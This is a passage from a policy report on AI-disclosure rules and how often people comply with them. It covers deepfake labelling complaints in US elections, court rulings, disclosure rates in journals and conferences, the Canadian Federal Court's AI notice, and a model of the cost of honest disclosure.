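| "Don't Rank Julia", an Oregon political committee | An apparently altered photograph of a county candidate | A donor to that candidate | With the Secretary of State in October |
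| Derrick Van Orden, congressman from Wisconsin | An allegedly fake image of his opponent | A local resident | With the Ethics Commission in October; no decision reported |

Most complainants were opponents of the people they complained about. In the West case, Bend Source's *Deschutes County candidate accused of illegal AI fake out on campaign website* found that a rival's campaign had paid the complainant's company about $20,000. This supports the critics' claim that campaigns use the laws to attack their rivals. But opponents also have the strongest reason to watch each other's advertisements, and election offices seldom have the staff to monitor them.

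Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, had posted at least 17 videos with apparent AI content by mid-July. They showed Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani in various guises, including as thieves, basketball players and *South Park* characters. His campaign called the videos satire. A spokesman for Hochul told ABC7 New York that they were "straight up lying" (*Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads*, 2026). New York requires a disclosure on "materially deceptive media" but exempts parody and satire. Many of the videos disclosed the use of AI at the end, but some did not (Hughes, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*, 2026).

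Jay Jacobs, who chairs the state Democratic committee, complained on 10 August. He also objected that Blakeman was paying for the advertisements partly with public matching funds. *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* (Cole, 2026) describes a video that Blakeman released in early September, after the complaint. It imitates a drug commercial and shows a realistic Hochul and Mamdani strolling through a park. The video stated who had paid for it but never mentioned AI, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). The satire exemption is easier to dispute here because a park is a more plausible setting than a cartoon, but the Board of Elections does not appear to have ruled on the video.

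Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, spent much of his re-election campaign posting AI images and videos. In one video, his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, appears to announce that she is running to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Lehr (2026), in *Cooke Campaign Demands Van Orden Stop Using AI Deepfake Attack Ads*, reports that Cooke's lawyers sent Van Orden a letter accusing him of defamation, a claim that does not require a labelling law, and demanding that he stop.

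Wisconsin's labelling law did not cover those posts because they did not count as advertisements. Then a Van Orden account promoted the candidates' 20 October debate with what Cooke's campaign says is a fake image of her. A resident complained that this was an unlabelled advertisement, and Van Orden's spokesperson called the complaint a publicity stunt (Redman, 2026, *Ethics Complaint Filed Over Rep. Van Orden’s Use of AI*). The law may therefore cover a notice for a debate but not a video in which a candidate seems to confess to corruption. The Ethics Commission had little time to act, with less than two weeks left before the election, and it appears not to have ruled by then.

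The Colorado case did end in a ruling. The Independence Institute's video showed the Democratic state senator Cathy Kipp as a cashier who refuses to give a customer change because the money should go to education. Kipp had sponsored a proposal to let the state keep revenue it would otherwise refund to taxpayers. She complained on 5 August, exactly 90 days before the election. The law applies within that 90-day period, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*.

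The video did have a disclaimer, which joked that nobody gets a human cashier any more. The state's Elections Division considered it inadequate, and hearing officer Macon Cowles agreed. The text was smaller than the other captions and stayed on screen for about three seconds. But Cowles dismissed the complaint because the law exempts satire and parody (Focal News, *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute*, 2026). The Division had argued that the video was political advocacy and did not parody anything Kipp had said or done. The decision does not bind Oregon, but Oregon's statute also leaves satire undefined, and Lockwood's videos are much further from reality than this video of a senator at a till.

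None of these six complaints seems to have produced a penalty before election day.

### When the facts are in doubt

Subtle fakes are harder to prove than obvious ones and more likely to deceive. For example, the "Don't Rank Julia" committee, which opposed Julia Brim-Edwards, a candidate for chair of Multnomah County in Oregon, published a photograph that closely resembles a frame from a television interview she gave in 2023. In the committee's version, her face is greyer and older, her expression is grim, and the leaves behind her have turned brown.

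OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) found that data embedded in a campaign photograph labeled it "made with Google AI", and two online detectors also indicated AI use. A donor who had helped the campaign said its volunteer website designer had told her the editing was done in Photoshop. The campaign removed the photograph from its website but left it on Instagram for at least another day.

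This case fits Oregon's definition better than Lockwood's does, because an original exists for comparison and a viewer could easily believe that Brim-Edwards looks like that. The Photoshop explanation may not help much, since the statute is not limited to AI. The state would still have to show that the changes materially altered the impression viewers got. The embedded data is useful evidence of AI use, but a campaign can remove such data by taking a screenshot.

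Accusers can also be wrong. In October the Oregon Journalism Project retracted its claim that a viral video of the county commissioner Nafisa Fai was a deepfake. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026) shows that the outlet had published a manipulated image that somebody had given it. The real clip showed an upside-down American flag behind her. A politician embarrassed by a genuine recording can call it a fake, so an authority that acts quickly on complaints may sometimes punish the person who published it.

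### What the Wesleyan figures measure

The most systematic count of AI advertisements comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University. In May, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) listed 33 advertisements with $19.7 million in spending, and 48 percent of them had a disclaimer. By 4 September, the list had grown to 164 advertisements worth almost $80 million, and 31 percent had a disclaimer, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The advertisements without one accounted for 78 percent of the spending.

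The 69 percent figure does not show that most campaigns were breaking the law. No federal law requires these disclaimers, and about 20 states do not require them either. Even in states that do, an advertisement may be exempt because it is satirical, ran too early in the year or used AI only for a harmless background. To calculate compliance, researchers would have to establish where and when each advertisement ran and whether the local law covered its content.

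The way the group found the advertisements also makes labelling look more common than it is. Its researchers searched for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for deepfakes. Searching for disclaimers favours labelled advertisements. The researchers also miss uses of AI that aren't obvious, and most of those advertisements are probably unlabelled, since a label would have revealed the AI use.

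The apparent decline in labelling since May may partly reflect a change in method. In May the group's coders had only begun to review advertisements, so the list depended more on disclaimers and press coverage. The September list also included advertisements that coders had flagged and the team had confirmed. If the group left its earlier classifications unchanged, about 35 of the 131 advertisements added over the summer (27 percent) had a disclaimer. Campaigns may have become less willing to label, or the coders may have become better at finding unlabelled advertisements.

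Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80 percent of the advertisements on the September list, and pro-Democratic sponsors paid for 11 percent. This helps explain why Lockwood and others see the labelling laws as partisan, even where both parties voted for them. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Dale Leal in October that the total had passed 200 advertisements and $100 million in spending. That spending is about 1 percent of the more than $10 billion the tracking firm AdImpact estimated for all campaign advertising.

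### The California and Hawaii rulings

Federal courts have ruled against the laws of two states. The California case began with a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, in which an AI imitation of her voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". The parody's creator, Christopher Kohls, sued when California enacted AB 2839 in September 2024. The law prohibited distributing materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election. It allowed satire only with a label whose text was at least as large as any other text in the video. Kohls showed that a label that size would leave no room for the picture in his video.

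Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. Because the law singled out speech by its content, he applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He accepted that California had a strong interest in honest elections, but he found the law too broad because it covered content that was only likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects and let a wide range of people sue. Critics of a false video could respond with their own speech, and people it injured could sue under existing defamation and privacy law. He also rejected the compulsory label on satire because the label's size would drown out the message. He did not reject every AI disclosure requirement, since his first ruling let stand one for spoken disclosures in audio-only content.

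A second California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down on a different ground, that federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Hawaii made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive AI content during much of an election year, unless the content had a disclaimer. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged the law, and a federal judge struck it down in early 2026 on free-speech grounds. In *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein attributes the defeats of both Hawaii and California to the lack of an exemption for satire. This slightly oversimplifies California's law, which exempted satire, but only if its creator accepted the label.

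Oregon's law is less vulnerable to these objections. It exempts unlabelled satire, leaves the wording and size of the disclosure to the campaign, and does not allow rivals to sue under it. But it still regulates political speech by its content, and it does not require proof that anyone intended to deceive voters. California also kept a narrower law, which neither lawsuit challenged, requiring political committees to label AI-generated advertisements. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) reports that California lawmakers were trying again in the summer of 2026, after a video showed Governor Gavin Newsom operating a robotic machine that picks his successor.

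State officials have to write exemptions broad enough to satisfy the courts, but broad exemptions give campaigns an easy defence. Michigan's experience suggests that a campaign can also obey a disclosure rule while ridiculing it. Aric Nesbitt, a candidate for governor, published an AI video in which he drives a tractor towards Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who has fallen to the ground. An AI-generated version of the state's attorney general reads the required notice at the end. By July, AI advertisements had led to only one complaint in the state (Hermani, 2026, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*).

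### Federal and European rules

The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write a rule on AI, and announced instead that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses. This resembles the courts' approach to fabricated citations. But the ban mainly concerns people who pretend to speak for another candidate or party, so it would not normally cover an attack advertisement that names its real sponsor. The FCC proposed disclosures for AI content in television and radio advertisements in 2024 but has not adopted them. House Democrats told Axios that they would push for a law on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won back the House.

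The European Union's AI Act imposes a general labelling duty. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake has had to disclose this, unless they do so in a purely personal, non-professional activity. A deepfake must resemble existing people, places or events and falsely appear authentic, so a depiction of Bynum with claws might not qualify. Unlike Oregon, the EU does not fully exempt satire, but it lets creators disclose the AI use in a way that does not spoil the work. This falls between Oregon's exemption and the label California demanded from Kohls. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

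A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label identifying them as political and naming their sponsor, and to disclose their cost and targeting. It deals more with money and targeting than with how the images were made. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU when the regulation took effect, because they considered it unworkable. Parties can still publish AI videos there as ordinary posts, which the AI Act covers but the advertising regulation may not.

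### What disclaimers do to viewers

Supporters of disclaimers hope they will stop viewers from believing false scenes. Clark and Lewandowsky tested warnings of this kind in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some were first given a general warning about deepfakes, and others were told that the video was fake. The specific warning reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Even participants who believed the warning often relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

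The people in those videos were not politicians, and viewers may judge a stranger differently from a candidate they already like or dislike. Still, the result matters for labelling laws because these participants saw a clear warning before the video began, while voters often get only a small notice partway through or at the end.

A label may have even less effect on an argument than on a false event. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Almost 95 percent of the people given a label believed it, but the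 labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them. This is reasonable, since an argument can be good no matter who wrote it. The finding suggests that lawmakers would gain little by extending labels from fabricated scenes to ordinary campaign text.

Labels can nevertheless hurt the candidate who uses them. Brennen and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates*, showed about 1,000 people advertisements from fictional candidates with Michigan's required disclaimer, Florida's, or no label. When an attack advertisement had a label, viewers thought less of the candidate who had run it. The effect could be smaller in a real campaign, where candidates have loyal supporters who may forgive them. People in other fields may also be trusted less when they disclose AI use, but a candidate has an opponent ready to exploit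 any loss of trust.

Supporters of labels could welcome this result, because a campaign that expects a label to hurt its standing may decide not to fabricate a scene. But a campaign can also avoid that harm by leaving out the label. The 164 advertisements on Wesleyan's September list averaged nearly half a million dollars in spending, about fifty times Oregon's maximum penalty. A campaign therefore has little financial reason to comply, particularly if it expects any ruling to come after the election.

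## How many people disclose when nobody can check

Journals are a good place to see whether people follow a disclosure rule when they are unlikely to be caught, because a paper usually looks normal even if ChatGPT redrafted its introduction. By contrast, a political campaign that leaves the disclaimer off a fake video still has to show the video, and its opponents can complain. Researchers have looked for disclosures in more than 200,000 papers and manuscripts.

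### Seventy-six disclosures in 75,172 papers

The largest count of published papers is in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), by He and Bu of Peking University. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2026. He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citations. In January 2025 about 70 percent had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. By October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

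He and Bu then estimated, mainly from abstracts, how much AI writing appeared in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. The amount rose steeply from 2023, and they found no significant difference in growth between journals with and without an AI policy. Bu told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that researchers were "voting with their keyboards". But this comparison is a poor test of a disclosure duty, because such a duty does not require anyone to use less AI.

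He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing, or about 0.1 percent. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70 percent of the journals had one, so we would expect roughly this share if the policies made no difference. However, journals vary in size, and 76 papers are too few to settle the matter.

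### The 40-to-1 ratio

He and Bu calculated that in early 2025, papers with statistical signs of AI writing outnumbered papers with a disclosure by roughly 40 to 1. Since 0.43 percent of papers disclosed AI use, this implies that about 17 percent showed signs of it.

The 17 percent figure is an estimate for the abstracts as a group. The method treats the adjectives in a large collection of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing and finds the proportions that best explain how often each adjective occurs. Suppose human authors use "intricate" once per 1,000 sentences and a language model uses it 21 times. If the collection contains it five times per 1,000 sentences, AI text makes up about a fifth of the mixture. The real calculation combines many adjectives. A 17 percent share could mean that AI wrote all of about one abstract in six, or that it reworded a few phrases in most of them.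 Formulaic technical prose and second-language writing habits can distort the estimate.

Some of the authors who did not disclose AI use may have had nothing to declare. Some publishers exempt light editing, and He and Bu could not distinguish polishing from drafting. They also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so an author whose paper appeared in 2024 may have submitted it before the journal required disclosure.

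The disclosure rate is probably too low as well. He and Bu reported statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but many journals want disclosures in a separate section before the references, and a few collect them in a cover letter or an online form that readers never see. The full texts they used also came disproportionately from open-access publishers, whose papers were easier to download.

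Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, drew a random sample of engineering journal articles, including some from subscription journals. Cokyasar searched everything except the reference lists and read the stored documents that the search flagged. No article from before 2023 disclosed AI writing help, while 1.1 percent of articles from 2024 and 3.7 percent from 2025 did.

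Most of those disclosures came from one publisher. In 2025, 7.0 percent of the Elsevier articles had a statement, compared with 2.2 percent at MDPI, 1.4 percent at both IEEE and Wiley, and none at the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry. Elsevier asks authors to put a separate declaration in the manuscript. Cokyasar concludes that the figures largely reflect where publishers ask for a declaration. He and Bu found so few disclosures, Cokyasar thinks, partly because their sample contained few of Elsevier's subscription articles.

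If 3.7 percent were the true rate across all fields and the 17 percent estimate were right, the ratio would be nearer 5 to 1 than 40 to 1, and most AI use would still go undisclosed. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines different fields and periods. The gap may be wider in the physical sciences, which include engineering in He and Bu's classification, because AI writing has grown fastest there.

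### When journals require an answer

BMJ Group, a medical publisher, has required authors to disclose and describe their AI use at submission since April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, examined the 25,114 research manuscripts that 49 of the publisher's journals received between then and November. Authors disclosed AI use for 1,431 of them (5.7 percent), and 87 percent of those authors said they had used it to improve their writing.

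Surveys from the same period found that 50 to 76 percent of researchers used AI in their work. These surveys covered research in general, so they counted people who used a chatbot to find papers or debug code but may have written their manuscripts without it. Comparing the disclosure rate with the survey figures would suggest that about nine in ten users did not disclose their use, which may overstate nondisclosure.

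Even fewer authors disclosed AI use when the JAMA Network required them to answer questions about it. According to Perlis and colleagues, authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7 percent) between September 2023 and May 2025. The monthly rate rose from 1.6 to 4.2 percent, which could reflect more AI use, more willingness to admit it, or both. Half of those who declared AI use said they used it for language and editing, while 8.2 percent said it had generated or drafted content.

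Reviewers declared AI use even less often, with rates no higher than 0.9 percent at any of the 13 journals. Perlis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the network's guidance forbids such use, so a reviewer who answers yes is admitting to a breach.

A compulsory question should lead more authors to disclose AI use. Those who have never read the policy learn that the journal expects disclosure, and those who would leave it out may hesitate to type a false "no". The BMJ and JAMA figures are far higher than He and Bu's 0.1 percent, but that comparison exaggerates the effect of the question. The medical publishers counted submitted manuscripts, including those they later rejected, whereas He and Bu counted published ones. An answer on a submission form may never appear in the article. Publication also takes months, so articles from early 2025 partly reflect what authors were doing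 in 2024. To measure the effect properly, a publisher could add the question at a randomly chosen half of its journals and compare the disclosure statements in manuscripts submitted to each half.

The disclosure rate in published articles in one medical field is close to the JAMA figure. Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026), in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, found statements in 51 of 2,046 articles from the first seven months of 2025. Of these 51 articles, 42 were by researchers working in countries where English is not the main language. These researchers may use AI more to help with their English, or they may feel that needing this help is a respectable reason to disclose it.

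### Conferences where most papers disclose

Computer scientists disclose far more often. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) used a language model to find disclosure statements in papers from two conferences. At ICLR 2026, which asked for a separate section on LLM use, 64 percent of submissions had one. At EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that let authors disclose in the text or on a checklist, 40 percent of accepted papers included a disclosure.

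| Papers examined | How the venue asks | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 75,172 papers in many fields, published since 2023 | Varies; usually in the author guidelines | 0.1% |
| 2,046 medical education articles, January–July 2025 | Varies by journal | 2.5% |
| 82,829 JAMA Network manuscripts, September 2023–May 2025 | Compulsory questions at submission | 2.7% |
| Sample of engineering articles, 2025 | Varies; Elsevier wants a separate declaration | 3.7% |
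| 25,114 BMJ Group manuscripts, April–November 2024 | Compulsory disclosure at submission | 5.7% |
| 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | Main text or checklist | 40% |
| 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 | Separate section in the paper | 64% |

The medical publishers also ask directly, so the way the conferences ask cannot explain the whole difference in disclosure. Computer scientists probably use AI more and find it less embarrassing to admit. The ICLR papers are also more than a year newer than most of the medical manuscripts, and the conference could reject papers with undisclosed AI use. Whatever the causes, disclosure does not have to be low, even where nobody can check most of the answers.

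Readers learn little from many of these statements, however. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that did not share authors. According to the statement, the model was used only to polish the language, and the authors took full responsibility. The detector Pangram classified the statement as AI-written. Some of these authors may have used AI only for polishing, but a copied statement is weak evidence of how AI was used in a particular manuscript.

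Authors also mostly disclose the uses that colleagues think least need disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability fell in the "rarely" range. Yet 96.5 percent of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and 2.1 percent mentioned synthetic data. Part of this gap must exist because far more people use AI to edit prose than to generate data. But an author who has done both can disclose only the editing and still look candid. Ans and colleagues saw a similar pattern in medical education and described it as "safe" disclosure, in which authors name the tool and accept responsibility but describe the use vaguely.

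### COPE's guidelines and the retractions so far

In 2025, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, gave journals a stronger official ground for punishing undisclosed AI use. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the revised guidelines recommend retracting papers for "any form of misrepresentation" and list "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" as an example, alongside fraud and fictitious authorship. Editors do not have to follow the guidelines. They also need clear evidence of misrepresentation, as Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* explains, and in most cases of undisclosed AI use they have none.

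Before the revision, journals seldom acted even when the evidence was visible in the published text. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) collects 500 papers with apparent traces of a chatbot. In 58, the authors seem to have pasted in "Regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT. Nearly half referred to the date of the model's last update or a similar limit on its knowledge.

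Journals had corrected 15 of the 500 papers, and retracted six of those. Journals changed five papers without public notice. Of the five formal corrections, only one brought the article into line with the publisher's disclosure policy. In another case, the journal published a notice admitting the AI use but left the chatbot's text in the article. Some of this inaction is unsurprising, since about four-fifths of the papers came from outside the major publishers, and some appeared in journals without a valid registration number. But about 100 of the papers came from major publishers, nearly all of which required disclosure.

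One of the retracted papers, published in *PLOS ONE*, had the phrase "regenerate response" in its reference list. After readers noticed it, the journal checked all 76 references and could not find 18 of them. The authors said they had used only Grammarly. If they had deleted the phrase, the invented references might still be in the literature.

Changes since COPE's revision are harder to identify. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), an analysis by the publisher MDPI, sorted the retractions that Retraction Watch recorded in 2025 by their main cause. Compromised peer review and paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) accounted for 43 percent, citation abuses for 23 percent and manipulated images or data for 15 percent. Undisclosed AI use was not among the top three. But MDPI counted only the most serious offence in each case, so a paper-mill article with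 undisclosed AI text counts as a paper-mill case. Publishers also write vague retraction notices because they fear being sued.

Enago's *Retractions are at an all-time high. How can you avoid it?* reports that journals retracted or investigated more than 200 papers in 2025 over "undisclosed or inappropriate AI use". Enago has a commercial interest in authors' worries because it sells them editing services, and its figure combines investigations with retractions and undisclosed use with inappropriate use. The figure still suggests that some journals now act, most visibly *Neurosurgical Review*, which withdrew 129 papers in one wave. No available count isolates papers retracted solely because their authors hid an otherwise permissible use of AI.

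Glynn wants journals to treat AI use the way they treat conflicts of interest. He argues that researchers learned to declare industry funding once declaring it became routine and hiding it had serious consequences. The analogy is imperfect because payments leave bank records and contracts that somebody can find later. Glynn accepts that much undeclared AI use is undetectable, but he thinks punishing the visible cases would make careless authors disclose in case they had left a trace.

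### Canada's Federal Court

Lawyers have disclosed even less than scientists. The Federal Court of Canada's first notice on AI, issued on 20 December 2023, required a declaration whenever someone had used AI "to create or generate new content" in a document for the Court (Pharma in Brief, *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings*, 2024). The sample declaration stated only that AI had generated content in the document. The May 2024 version added a sample that identifies the AI-generated paragraphs, which helps an opponent decide what to check.

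That version also set out the co-author test and the promise not to hold a declaration against anyone. The Federal Court exempted software that only follows fixed instructions, such as voice recognition and document editing. It also applied the rule to people without lawyers, because they do not have a lawyer's professional duties and it wanted to treat everyone alike.

By the start of November 2024, Canada's Federal Court had received two declarations of AI use, one in English and one in French. It responded by posting videos on YouTube. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes the English video, in which Justice Alan Diner says that among an expected 24,000 cases "we know that more than two have used artificial intelligence".

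Diner offered lawyers a simpler test. They must declare AI use if the AI did something they would previously have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases on a point must declare it, even after checking every one. A lawyer who has AI assess the other side's argument and copies parts of the answer must declare that too. Lawyers don't have to declare grammar checkers or legal research software. That distinction was reasonably clear when research software only searched, but many of these products now generate answers too. Diner's test also seems broader than the notice, which concerns content that AI provided directly. A lawyer who reads the cases a chatbot suggested and then writes the argument alone could plausibly think the notice doesn't apply.

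The videos had little immediate effect. The Court received almost 28,000 filings that year, and Paul Crampton, then chief justice, told CBA National that "three or four" included declarations, so at most two declarations arrived in the last two months. Even four would be only one in 7,000, well below the rate He and Bu found in journals. In October 2025, Crampton told Schmitz that the Court still received very few, although more than half the lawyers at conferences raised their hands when someone asked who used AI. Those lawyers may not have used AI for court documents, but with so many users it is hard to believe that only one filing in 7,000 involved it.

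The June 2025 order against the immigration lawyer in *Hussein* was the Federal Court's first personal penalty for undisclosed AI use. He apologised to the Court and explained that he had trusted the research tool in good faith, had been short of time because his clients gave instructions late, and had not charged them. Associate Judge Moore accepted much of this but noted that his letter did not mention the Court's notice.

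Moore had taken a harsher view in her earlier decision. According to McCarthy Tétrault, she found that his late admission and his first explanation amounted to an attempt to mislead the Court. She kept the sum to $100 partly because he had earned nothing and partly because the government's lawyers had not responded to any of the Court's four directions about the missing cases. She thought they should have reported the missing cases if they noticed them. This is a problem for the theory behind the rule, that a declaration prompts the other side to check. Diner had said he hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking, but in *Hussein* the Court had to do it.

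The penalties have since become heavier, although the rule seems to be the same. Singh (2026) reports in *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing* that in March 2026 the Court ordered a national Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer, who had relied on invented cases, to pay solicitor-client costs. These cover much more of an opponent's legal bill than an ordinary award. The Court also refused them extra time to bring their claim. The Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still refers litigants to the 2024 notice and the video, and no newer version appears to have replaced them. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, a tribunal whose decisions the Federal Court reviews, now has its own notice, *Use of artificial intelligence in IRB proceedings*. The notice has been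 in force since September 2026. It covers content "created or materially changed by AI" and makes parties responsible for whatever they present.

All of these penalties followed the discovery of a false citation. No Canadian lawyer appears to have been penalized for failing to declare an accurate AI-written argument, so the Court's threats mainly give lawyers a reason to check the cases they cite.

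### Why people stay silent

Crampton saw three possible explanations for the missing declarations: lawyers were not using AI, did not know about the rule, or were ignoring it on purpose. The journal studies suggest a fourth, that people know the rule but do not think it covers what they did.

Lack of AI use can't explain why so few journal papers disclose it. Cokyasar tracked 31 words that language models overuse, such as "underscore" and "pivotal". By 2025 they appeared in engineering abstracts about twice as often as expected from their earlier trend, while similar formal words that models don't overuse became less common. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for court filings. The Federal Court could produce one by comparing the vocabulary of its filings before and after ChatGPT. The court could then tell, without accusing anyone, whether hundreds or thousands of declarations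 are missing.

Some people don't disclose their AI use because they don't know about the rule. The lawyer in *Hussein* wrote to the Court about his AI use without mentioning its notice, and the Court's video had a little over 400 views when Schmitz reported on it. The high rate at Elsevier also suggests that many authors disclose when they have a place to do it. But authors at BMJ and JAMA journals cannot submit without meeting the requirement, and few of them disclose any AI use. Either medical researchers use AI on far fewer manuscripts than the surveys imply, or many of them know about the rule and still don't disclose.

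Unclear thresholds probably account for some of those authors. The researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey disagreed widely about which uses need disclosing, and they saw less need for disclosure when a human had closely supervised the AI. An author who rewrote every AI sentence may sincerely answer no when asked about AI use. Other authors can no longer give a full account of their use. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) describes an editors' panel where an audience member had consulted many models in about 100 exchanges while formulating a mathematical model, and could not reconstruct which had contributed what. Glynn blames publishers for some of the confusion and told Bradford that publishers should stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where it ends.

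Fear is the hardest explanation to test from disclosure counts. He and Bu suggest that authors stay silent because they worry about stricter scrutiny and damage to their reputation, and call this a "cautious approach". Glynn calls the silence "a lie", and both descriptions could be accurate, since people often lie out of caution. If authors mainly feared rejection, they might disclose less at selective journals, but AlFayyad and colleagues found no link between disclosure and a journal's acceptance rate or impact factor. This is weak evidence against fear, because AI use may also vary between journals. Few lawyers declared AI use even after the Federal Court promised not to hold a declaration against anyone, but the promise could not reassure lawyers who never read the notice. Those who did read it may worry more about clients who object to paying for a chatbot's work.

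Anonymous surveys help show whether people hide their AI use because they fear the consequences or because they misunderstand the rules. In ICML's survey, more than a fifth of the reviewers under the ban admitted breaking it. Most of them almost certainly understood the rule, since the ban was complete, and they told the truth once it carried no risk. A journal could survey its own authors anonymously and compare the result with what they declared under their names.

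Journals could also make small changes to the form to find out why authors don't disclose. If authors are unsure what counts, replacing one general question with a list (translation, drafting, data analysis and so on) should produce many more disclosures. A journal could test whether authors are afraid of the editor by telling a random half of them that nobody will see the answer until after the decision. Either experiment would cost a large publisher very little, since it already collects the answers.

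## Whether honest disclosure leaves people worse off

Authors who hide their AI use because they fear an editor's reaction may have judged their situation correctly. For people who care only about their own interests, the decision depends on the cost of admitting AI use (*d*), the chance that somebody will prove they hid it (*p*), and the sanction they would then suffer (*s*). Such people disclose when

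*d* < *p* × *s*

Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, and that getting caught hiding it is as bad for the author as losing 50 points. Disclosure is then better for the author only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 10 percent (5 divided by 50). If the chance is 2 percent, an author who hides AI use loses the equivalent of 1 point on average, compared with 5 points for one who discloses it.

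The inequality shows whether honest people lose out to dishonest ones. It doesn't predict what everyone will do, since people also disclose out of conscience or habit. Honest people will often lose out, because *p* is usually low. Even ICML's hidden instructions probably caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke the ban, judging by how many others admitted it in the anonymous survey. For a Canadian lawyer who uses AI and checks the result carefully, *p* is close to zero.

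### The cost to people who used no AI

People who used no AI have nothing to disclose, but an institution may wrongly conclude that they hid something. If the chance of this is *q*, they lose *q* × *s* on average. With a 1 percent chance and the same 50-point sanction, the average loss is half a point, but among 7,000 such authors, 70 would lose 50 points each and the rest would lose nothing. Doubling the sanction would make disclosure worthwhile at a detection chance of 5 percent instead of 10, but it would also double what those 70 lose. If *q* exceeded 10 percent with the 50-point sanction, authors who had used no AI would do better to claim falsely that they had.

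Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, analyse this choice in more detail for creators on platforms such as YouTube. In their model, audiences value content less when it carries an AI label, and less still when the platform catches the creator hiding AI use. In one illustration, the platform detects 60 percent of AI content, and being caught hiding AI use takes a further 20 percent off the content's labelled value. Their formulas then imply that creators will disclose without any formal penalty if the label reduces the content's value by less than about 23 percent. If the platform caught only 5 percent of AI content, that threshold would fall to about 1 percent.

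The model leaves out the harm to honest creators who don't use AI, because it assumes that those the platform wrongly flags can get the flag reversed on appeal without losing anything.

### How much trust people lose

The best-known estimates of how much disclosure reduces trust come from *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). In each of its 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, participants placed less trust in people or firms that disclosed AI use. Ober (2025) reports some of the figures in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less when the designers disclosed it.

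Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell less among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

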